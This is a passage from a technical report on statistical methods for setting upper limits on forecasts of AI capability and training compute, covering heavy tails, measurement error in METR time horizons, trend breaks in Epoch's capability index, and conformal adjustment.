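| 2022 | 5 | 16 | 22 |
| 2023 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Total | 17 | 53 | 77 |

No single power law fits the totals well. A power law through the first and last totals has a γ of about 1.5, but the first two totals give about 1.0 and the last two about 3.1, so the tail seems to thin out near the top. If models were spread equally over orders of magnitude, the totals would be about 26, 51 and 77, which is fairly close to the actual totals.

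The largest run's share of total compute also points to a heavy tail. In 2023, when the data set had compute estimates for 44 models, Gemini Ultra used 37 percent of the recorded total. If compute were exponentially distributed, the largest of 44 models would use about 10 percent on average. GPT-3 used 46 percent of the recorded total in 2020.

Raw training compute is therefore heavy-tailed across models, at least over the range that the data cover. This matters less than it seems for forecasting, the main use of the curves in this report, because their input is the logarithm of compute. If models are spread equally over orders of magnitude, log compute has a flat distribution between two bounds, and all its moments are finite. Data are still scarce at the top, however. Only 17 models in four years came within a factor of 3.2 of the largest run, so an estimated capability boundary at frontier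 compute depends on very few models.

### Next year's largest run is a separate question

Chips, power and money limit how far next year's largest run can exceed expectations, so treating it as the largest of several dozen draws from this distribution would overstate the upper tail. With γ = 1.5, the 0.95 quantile of that maximum would be about 50 times its median, and no developer could acquire the resources for a run fifty times larger than expected within a year.

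The same calculation also fails to explain past growth. The largest of N draws grows roughly in proportion to N^γ, and Epoch AI estimates that the number of notable models with known compute grows by 18 percent a year. The extra draws alone would make the largest run grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but frontier compute has grown by a factor of about five a year.

Both forecasts of model counts therefore treat the largest run separately. Epoch AI calculates its compute by multiplying the FLOP per second that the hardware budget can buy by the length of the run. Hardware spending is the most uncertain part. By 2030 it reaches $200 billion in the median scenario, $30 billion if investors are disappointed and $1 trillion if they expect AI to automate much of the economy. The high scenario is five times the median, far less than 50 times, even though it is for several years ahead.

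Kumar and Manning instead forecast total training compute and assume the largest run uses between 5 and 50 percent of it. Neither forecast gives the largest run a power-law tail. Kumar and Manning put fixed bounds on the run's share of compute, and Epoch AI uses a lognormal distribution for its length. These are modelling choices, not findings about the tail, and Epoch AI says it did not model extreme changes in algorithms or hardware. But a budget constraint is a good reason to expect a thinner tail for the next run than for the spread across models.

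A planner's limit for the next frontier model should be based on this second kind of uncertainty. Adding a thousand hobby models to the data would greatly widen the spread across models without changing what the richest developer can afford.

### Do logarithms solve the problem?

The obvious reply to worries about heavy tails is to take logarithms. If y follows a power law starting at 1, then

P(ln y > z) = e^(−z/γ),

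which is an exponential distribution with a mean of γ. All its moments are finite, however large γ was.

Logarithms also make expectiles easier to use. The coverage of a 0.95 expectile depends on γ in hours, but in log hours it is 92 percent for every exact power law, because changing γ only stretches the exponential distribution. The 0.976 expectile then always matches the 0.95 quantile, so the forecaster can use it without knowing γ. Real data follow a power law only approximately, but not needing γ is still an advantage.

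The drawback of taking logs is that an expectile in log hours balances ratios instead of differences, so it gives a different limit from an expectile in hours, as in the earlier lognormal example. With a heavier tail, the expectile in hours may not exist. If γ = 1 and the shortest possible horizon is one hour, the 0.95 expectile in log hours converts to about 12 hours, even though there is no 0.95 expectile in hours.

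Taking logs also changes model averaging. If two curves give limits of 20 and 80 hours, their equal-weighted average is 50 hours, but averaging in logs gives 40. The cross-validated weights also differ, because in logs, predicting 1 hour when the outcome is 2 gives the same loss as predicting 50 hours when the outcome is 100.

The planner's losses remain on the original scale. If damage grows with every hour by which the horizon exceeds the limit, the expected damage depends on the average excess. When the horizon exceeds a 20-hour limit, the average excess is 20 hours for γ = 0.5, 60 hours for γ = 0.75, and infinite for γ of 1 or more. Even when it is infinite, the 0.95 quantile is still the best limit for a planner with a cost ratio of 19 to 1, because the differences in cost between limits stay finite. But the expected damage is then infinite whatever limit the planner chooses, and a forecast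 in log hours does not show this.

Sometimes the logarithm itself has a heavy tail. The hyperbolic curve from the invented frontier, 104 + 224/(4 − t), becomes infinite after four years. If the forecaster instead considers every date between three and five years equally likely, the median forecast for three years from now is still 328, but the 0.95 quantile is 2,344 and the mean is infinite, because this forecast has γ = 1. Even if the scale is already the logarithm of a time horizon, the heavy tail remains. It comes from uncertainty about the curve, and well-behaved past data cannot rule it out, however much there is.

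### Thirty models leave one or two above the curve

Even with thin tails, a forecaster has very few observations in the upper tail. Of 30 frontier models, 1.5 on average should lie above the 0.95 quantile curve. A straight line fitted by quantile regression at 0.95 will normally pass exactly through two of the models and leave at most one above it. The other 27 or more affect the line only by lying below it.

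The usual normal approximation is poor here. For a plain sample of 30, the estimated 0.95 quantile is the second-largest value. Its true coverage is between about 85 and 99 percent in nine samples out of ten, whatever the distribution. The tail index determines how much the value of the limit varies as a result. For the simple power law with γ = 0.5, the true quantile is 4.5, and the estimate falls between 2.6 and 9.1 in nine samples out of ten. The normal approximation gives a symmetric range of 1.5 to 7.4, which is too low at both ends.

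Chernozhukov (2005) derived the large-sample distribution of extreme quantile regression estimates in *Extremal Quantile Regression*. If the expected number of points above the curve stays fixed as the sample grows, the estimates approach a non-normal distribution that depends on γ and is determined by the few most extreme observations. If that number keeps growing with the sample, a normal approximation is valid. With an expected 1.5 points above the curve, a forecaster should use the extreme-value approximation for standard errors and intervals.

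Better intervals don't make the estimate itself more precise. One way to use more of the data is to fit a curve at a lower level and extrapolate along the power law:

limit at 0.95 = limit at 0.80 × (0.20/0.05)^γ.

With 30 models, about six lie above the 0.80 curve, compared with 1.5 above the 0.95 curve. The multiplier is 1.4 for γ = 0.25, 2 for γ = 0.5 and 2.8 for γ = 0.75, so the forecaster now has to estimate γ. The standard choice is the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the top observations to the threshold. With six observations, its standard error is about γ/√6, or 0.2 if γ is 0.5. An error of that size in either direction changes the multiplier from 2 to about 1.5 or 2.7.

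Extrapolation makes the estimate depend on an assumption about the tail instead of on two models. It also requires the tail to have the same shape at every level of compute or at every date, and 30 models are too few to confirm that. This is another reason to estimate the trend from all the models and use the largest errors only to set the margin.

### Lopsided errors in time horizons

So far we have treated the outcomes as exact, but METR's time horizons are estimates with large, uneven errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra reports an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is the 12-hour estimate divided by 2.3, and the upper end is the estimate multiplied by 5.5, so the interval is lopsided even in logs and a lognormal error doesn't describe it.

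The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This made the intervals for recent models much narrower, but within weeks Opus 4.6 was again near the limit of what the tasks could measure. No task took people longer than 30 hours, so the data could hardly rule out a horizon of 66 hours.

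In a research note written that March, METR examined other sources of error. The task times are noisy. 80 percent of single timed attempts by human experts are within about a factor of 3 of the true time. Where nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, METR used an estimate, and 80 percent of those are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on this result, because adding similar noise in simulations had effects ranging from none to an increase of 150 percent.

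The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional failure on one of them flattens the whole curve and moves the 50 percent point to longer tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the modified results were strictly better.

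Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, though nearly all stayed inside the published intervals. So the interval's long upper side is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was much better than a 12-hour horizon implies. But ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts, which METR ignores when it calculates task times, raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the intervals by 14 percent.

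Measurement errors raise an estimated upper limit even when they average to zero. Suppose that true log horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that measurement adds independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.64, roughly what the width of the Opus 4.6 interval implies. The 0.95 limit is then 1.9 times the trend for true horizons and 3.5 times for measured ones. A forecaster who fits a 0.95 curve to METR's estimates gets the higher limit, which is right for predicting METR's next published figure but nearly twice as high as necessary for a planner who cares about the model's true horizon.

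The models that determine a 0.95 quantile curve are likely to have the largest upward measurement errors. The newest models have the least certain horizons and the most influence on where the curve goes next. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving uncertain horizons less weight and estimating measurement error separately from the real variation between models.

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November ease the shortage at the top, but Faisal reports that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that estimates were used for only 29 percent of tasks in the earlier set. Errors in these estimates will average out over many tasks if they are independent, but a shared bias about how long week-long projects take would shift every horizon near the frontier, and adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

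## Changes of trend and validation in time order

Cross-validated weighting relies on the held-out data resembling the outcomes to be forecast. A regime shift, meaning a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, breaks this assumption because the held-out AI models all come from the old trend, while next year's model will come from the new one. Weights that were optimal for past data can then produce a limit that fails immediately.

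### Filling gaps and extending a curve

Random folds also test an easier task than forecasting, because they usually require only interpolation between older and newer models, whereas a forecast extends the curve past the last data point.

Suppose an index stands at 100, 106, 112, 126, 140 and 154 in successive years. A line with a bend at the third score predicts any left-out score exactly from the other five, so validation with random folds gives an error of zero. Expanding-window validation gives an error for the fourth year, because a forecaster who had only the first three scores would have predicted 118, 8 points too low, whether or not the formula allowed a bend.

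The two kinds of validation can also favour different curves. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fitted several formulas for a model's error, or loss, to the same sets of training runs. They tested the formulas by leaving out random fifths of the data and, separately, roughly the tenth of the runs that used the most compute. The table compares their formula with an older one by Muennighoff and co-authors. It gives typical prediction errors in the logarithm of the loss, so 0.08 means about 8 percent. The last column, calculated from those errors, shows the weight on Bryant and Liu's formula if a forecaster weights the two in inverse proportion to their squared errors.

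| Training runs | Left out | Error, Bryant and Liu | Error, Muennighoff | Weight on Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (small models trained on children's stories) | Random fifths | 0.076 | 0.084 | 55% |
| TinyStories | Most compute | 0.183 | 0.079 | 16% |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind language models) | Random fifths | 0.028 | 0.014 | 20% |
| Chinchilla | Most compute | 0.008 | 0.019 | 85% |

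The preferred formula changes in both data sets, but in opposite directions, so a forecaster can't fix the problem just by distrusting the more flexible curve. The results for the largest runs are fairly reliable. When Bryant and Liu refitted both formulas to resampled data, theirs did better in 6 percent of resamples on TinyStories and 99 percent on Chinchilla. The random-fold results are less reliable, since their formula's error on Chinchilla ranged from 0.005 to 0.090 across the five folds. The runs are ordered by compute, not by date, and each data set used a single training recipe, so the test shows that extrapolation is difficult even without a regime shift.

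A forecaster can keep cross-validation by leaving out more neighbours of each observation to be predicted. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, studied forecasts made h periods ahead. The errors of neighbouring forecasts are correlated because the forecasts cover many of the same periods. If only one observation is left out of the fit, its neighbours still carry part of its error, and cross-validation favours curves with too many constants. In an extreme case, the right penalty for extra constants is h times the usual one. Hansen therefore leaves out every observation less than h periods away from the one to be predicted, and shows that this gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the forecast error. In his simulations with 50 observations, weights chosen this way had the lowest error in nearly every setting.

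The best weights also depend on the forecast horizon. In one simulation, Hansen averaged a fitted model with a constant forecast. The best weight on the fitted model was close to 1 for forecasts one period ahead and close to 0 for twelve periods ahead, unless the series was very persistent. Weights that work for forecasting AI capability a month ahead may therefore be wrong for forecasting it a year ahead.

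For a one-year forecast, Hansen's method leaves out a year of models on each side of the one being predicted, which removes much of the data when the whole history covers three or four years. The fit can still include models released after the gap. His proofs also assume that the statistical properties of the data stay the same over time, so they do not cover regime shifts.

### A missed change in the Epoch Capabilities Index

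Epoch AI estimates that the frontier of its capabilities index (ECI) rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. A forecast made just before the change by extending the slower line for a year would have been 8 points too low, even if the new trend had started where the old one ended.

The safety margin would not have made up for this. If models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 95 percent limit lies only about 3.3 points (1.645 × 2) above it. The new trend passes that limit after five months. By the end of the year, the limit's true coverage is about 1 percent.

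The real change was larger, because the level jumped too. Epoch AI's two fitted lines were already about 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and about 12.5 points apart a year later.

A forecaster at the time would have done even worse. Only five of the ten models used to fit the slower line had come out before the first reasoning models. A least-squares line through those five, using today's scores, rises by just 2.3 points a year. Even with a full allowance for the uncertainty of such a short fit, its 95 percent limit for September 2025 is about 137, below the 150 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025.

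No weighting could have removed this limit, because a weighted average is never higher than its highest curve. Reaching GPT-5's 150 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 would have required at least one curve in the set to rise by nearly 18 points a year, and the first five scores showed no sign of such a rapid rise.

Epoch AI now publishes an interval for the score of the next record-setting model. Its upper end is a 95 percent limit, the kind a planner needs. For 1 January 2027, that limit is 176.4, about 6.4 points above the trend. The interval allows for scatter and for uncertainty in the scores and the slope, but it assumes that the trend line for reasoning models continues.

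### Real changes and revised measurements

METR's doubling time for time horizons is often said to have fallen from seven months to about four. The figures from METR's January 2026 update show that this comparison mixes two things, because METR changed its set of tasks at the same time:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the oldest models) |
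| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the old tasks, counting only models since 2023 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 165 days. Switching to the new tasks shortens it further, to 131 days. In doublings per year, the pace rises from 1.9 to 2.2 to 2.8, so nearly two thirds of the increase comes from the new tasks. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which makes the line between them steeper.

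Some of the acceleration is probably real, since the doubling time also shortens down each column, where the tasks mostly stay the same. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR noted a possible speed-up in its original report in March 2025, but only six data points supported it. By October 2026, Metavert put the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95 percent interval from 104 to 158.

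Corrections to the estimates can also look like slowdowns. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier ones by less. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20 percent reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

The estimated acceleration in the ECI changed little after one revision. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gave rates of about 8 and 15 points a year, using data back to 2021 and a break in April 2024. The revised rates are 6 and 14, using only models since 2023 and splitting them by type. The difference between the two rates is therefore 7 points a year in the first estimate and 8 in the revision. However, Lewis warns in *General capability and capabilities generally* that the ECI and METR's horizons may share a measurement artefact, so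 their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

It is also unclear when the change happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 for the ECI and in October 2024 for METR's time horizons. A piecewise fit in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts it in February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model. If the earlier date is right, reasoning models cannot be the whole cause, and a curve that splits models into reasoning and non-reasoning changes slope at the wrong date.

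Revisions to the index also complicate validation in time order. Epoch AI estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together from periodically updated results, so new results can change old scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026. A forecaster who tests a 2024 cutoff on today's index uses information that nobody had in 2024. A valid test requires copies of the index saved at each cutoff date.

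The clearest change in compute so far is in the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Training compute has kept growing fivefold a year. It can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if training runs get longer or use a larger share of the chips.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, but beyond about nine months, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Compute growth would then slow from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4), unless developers compensated, for example by using more chips. A slowdown would make an upper limit extrapolated over time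 too high, which would cost the planner money but would not be dangerous.

The newest possible change of trend is an acceleration, which METR examined in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually good access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

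METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make part of the acceleration a measurement error, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not causing the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

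Public scores also suggest a faster recent rise, but such estimates are sensitive to the end date. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower in July, so extending the second period by six weeks reduces its rate to 19 points a year.

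### What the remedies guarantee and cost

To compare the remedies, suppose the frontier gets one new score each quarter, with a scatter of 2 points. Its slope then rises from 6 to 14 points a year, without a jump, and the forecaster wants an upper limit for one year ahead.

The simplest remedy is to fit the line only to recent data. The table shows how far the central forecast falls below the new trend for different windows. It also shows the margin that a 95 percent limit needs when the trend has not changed, to allow for the scatter and the uncertainty of the line.

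| Window | Shortfall, forecast made 6 months after the change | Shortfall, forecast made 12 months after the change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 quarters | 2.8 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 8 quarters | 7.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 20 quarters | 10.6 | 11.5 | 3.8 |

A one-year window recovers fully within a year, but its margin is more than twice that of the five-year window, and the planner has to use that wider margin every year, whether or not anything changes. A two-year window is a poor compromise here, because a year after the change its limit still has a true coverage of only about 57 percent. No window helps with forecasts made before the change.

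Discounting old errors is a softer version of the same idea. The forecaster keeps all the data but gives each validation error less weight as it ages. If the weight halves every year, a long history of quarterly errors is equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones.

How quickly the averaging weights change depends on the loss. At τ = 0.95, the loss from a shortfall is 19 times the loss from an overshoot of the same size. If a fast curve overshot by 8 points on each of 38 old forecasts, two 8-point shortfalls by the slow curve produce the same total loss. With a one-year half-life, the old overshoots never add up to more than about 6 recent ones, so a single recent shortfall outweighs them all. However, one lucky model or one measurement error can also determine the weights.

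A forecaster can update the weights after every outcome instead of waiting to run cross-validation again. One rule is the exponential weighting described earlier, in which each curve's weight is proportional to exp(−λ × its total loss). Suppose λ = 1, two curves start with equal weights, and the fast curve overshot by 8 points on each of 20 old forecasts while the slow curve was exact. The fast curve's weight is then 0.03 percent. If the slow curve undershoots the next outcome by 8 points and the fast curve is exact, the fast curve's weight rises to 40 percent. If the same thing happens again, it rises to 99.9 percent.

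With a suitable λ, the total loss from such updating over T forecasts with M curves exceeds that of the best single curve by at most B·√(T·ln M / 2), where B is the largest possible loss on one forecast. This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one with a regime shift. For 8 curves and 20 forecasts, it is 4.6 times B, which is too loose to reassure a planner. The bound is also relative to the best curve in the set, so the total loss can still be large if every curve misses the change.

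A curve with a break can fit the new trend while still using the old data, but the new slope has to be estimated from the data after the break. In the invented case, four quarterly scores estimate that slope with a standard error of about 3.6 points a year, so a change of 8 points a year only begins to be distinguishable from noise after a year. Searching for the date of the break adds uncertainty, and the fitted break gives no information about the next change. Epoch AI notes that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations may be gradual.

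Conformal adjustment sets the margin from past errors, and Bryant and Liu adapt it to extrapolation. They sort training runs by compute, fit a formula to the lowest 40 percent, predict the rest and record the errors. They repeat this with the cutoff raised by 5 percentage points at a time until it passes 85 percent, then use the quantiles of all the errors as the margins. A capability forecaster would sort by release date instead and keep only the errors at the horizon of interest, since errors just past the cutoff are usually smaller than errors a year past it.

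For a 95 percent upper limit, the margin is the k-th smallest of n past shortfalls, where k is 0.95·(n + 1) rounded up. Coverage is at least 95 percent if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the past errors and the new one is equally likely. With 19 errors, the margin is the largest of them, so it adjusts fully after one large miss. Full adjustment takes two large misses with 39 errors and five with 99. With fewer than 19 errors, no finite margin guarantees 95 percent coverage. Nineteen separate one-year errors would require 19 years of data, and overlapping errors are not exchangeable in general. Even separate errors are not exchangeable when the trend changes. In September 2024, every past error came from the old trend, and those errors could not have produced a margin of 12 points.

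Adaptive conformal methods drop exchangeability and correct the limit as misses occur. The forecaster aims for a miss rate a, which starts at 0.05, and changes it after each outcome:

new a = a + g·(0.05 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, and g sets the speed. A miss lowers a and so raises the next limit. If a reaches zero or less, the limit becomes infinite and cannot be exceeded, so a never falls below −0.95·g. Adding up the changes over T forecasts gives

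number of misses ≤ 0.05·T + 0.05/g + 0.95.

For 20 forecasts this allows at most two misses if g = 0.05 and six if g = 0.01, whatever happens to the trend.

This is the strongest guarantee of any remedy here, but it relies heavily on infinite limits. With 30 past errors, the conformal margin is infinite whenever a is below 1/31. For g = 0.05, a single miss pushes a below that threshold and makes the next twelve limits infinite. For g = 0.01, it takes two misses in a row to reach the threshold. If the software substitutes the largest past error for infinity, the guarantee no longer applies. Feedback is also slow, since a forecaster who issues a one-year limit every month may issue a dozen before knowing whether the first one held.

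All these methods react to a change after it has begun. Only an explicit probability of a future break raises the limit in advance. The forecaster mixes two scenarios, one in which the trend continues and one in which it breaks at a random date within the year, and takes the 0.95 quantile of the mixture. The next table shows the resulting limits for breaks like the one in the ECI, where the slope increases by 8 points a year. The last column adds a jump of 4.7 points. The calculations assume that the current slope is known and that the scatter is 2 points.

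| Chance of a break within a year | 95% margin, slope change only | 95% margin, slope change and jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| 25% | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 12.7 |

The limit can adjust before any misses occur, and its coverage is right if the assumed probability and size of the break are right. Past data provide little basis for estimating either. The ECI record contains one clear break in the three and a half years from March 2023 to September 2026, which suggests a chance of about 25 percent a year. But if breaks occur at random at a constant rate, one break is compatible with an annual chance anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 80 percent. Lorica reports that METR's findings at Anthropic showed no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is a reason not to choose a figure near the bottom of that range.

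The planner also has to decide whether the next break could include a jump. If the chance of a break is 10 percent, allowing for a jump adds 4 points to the margin, twice as much as raising that chance to 25 percent without allowing for a jump.
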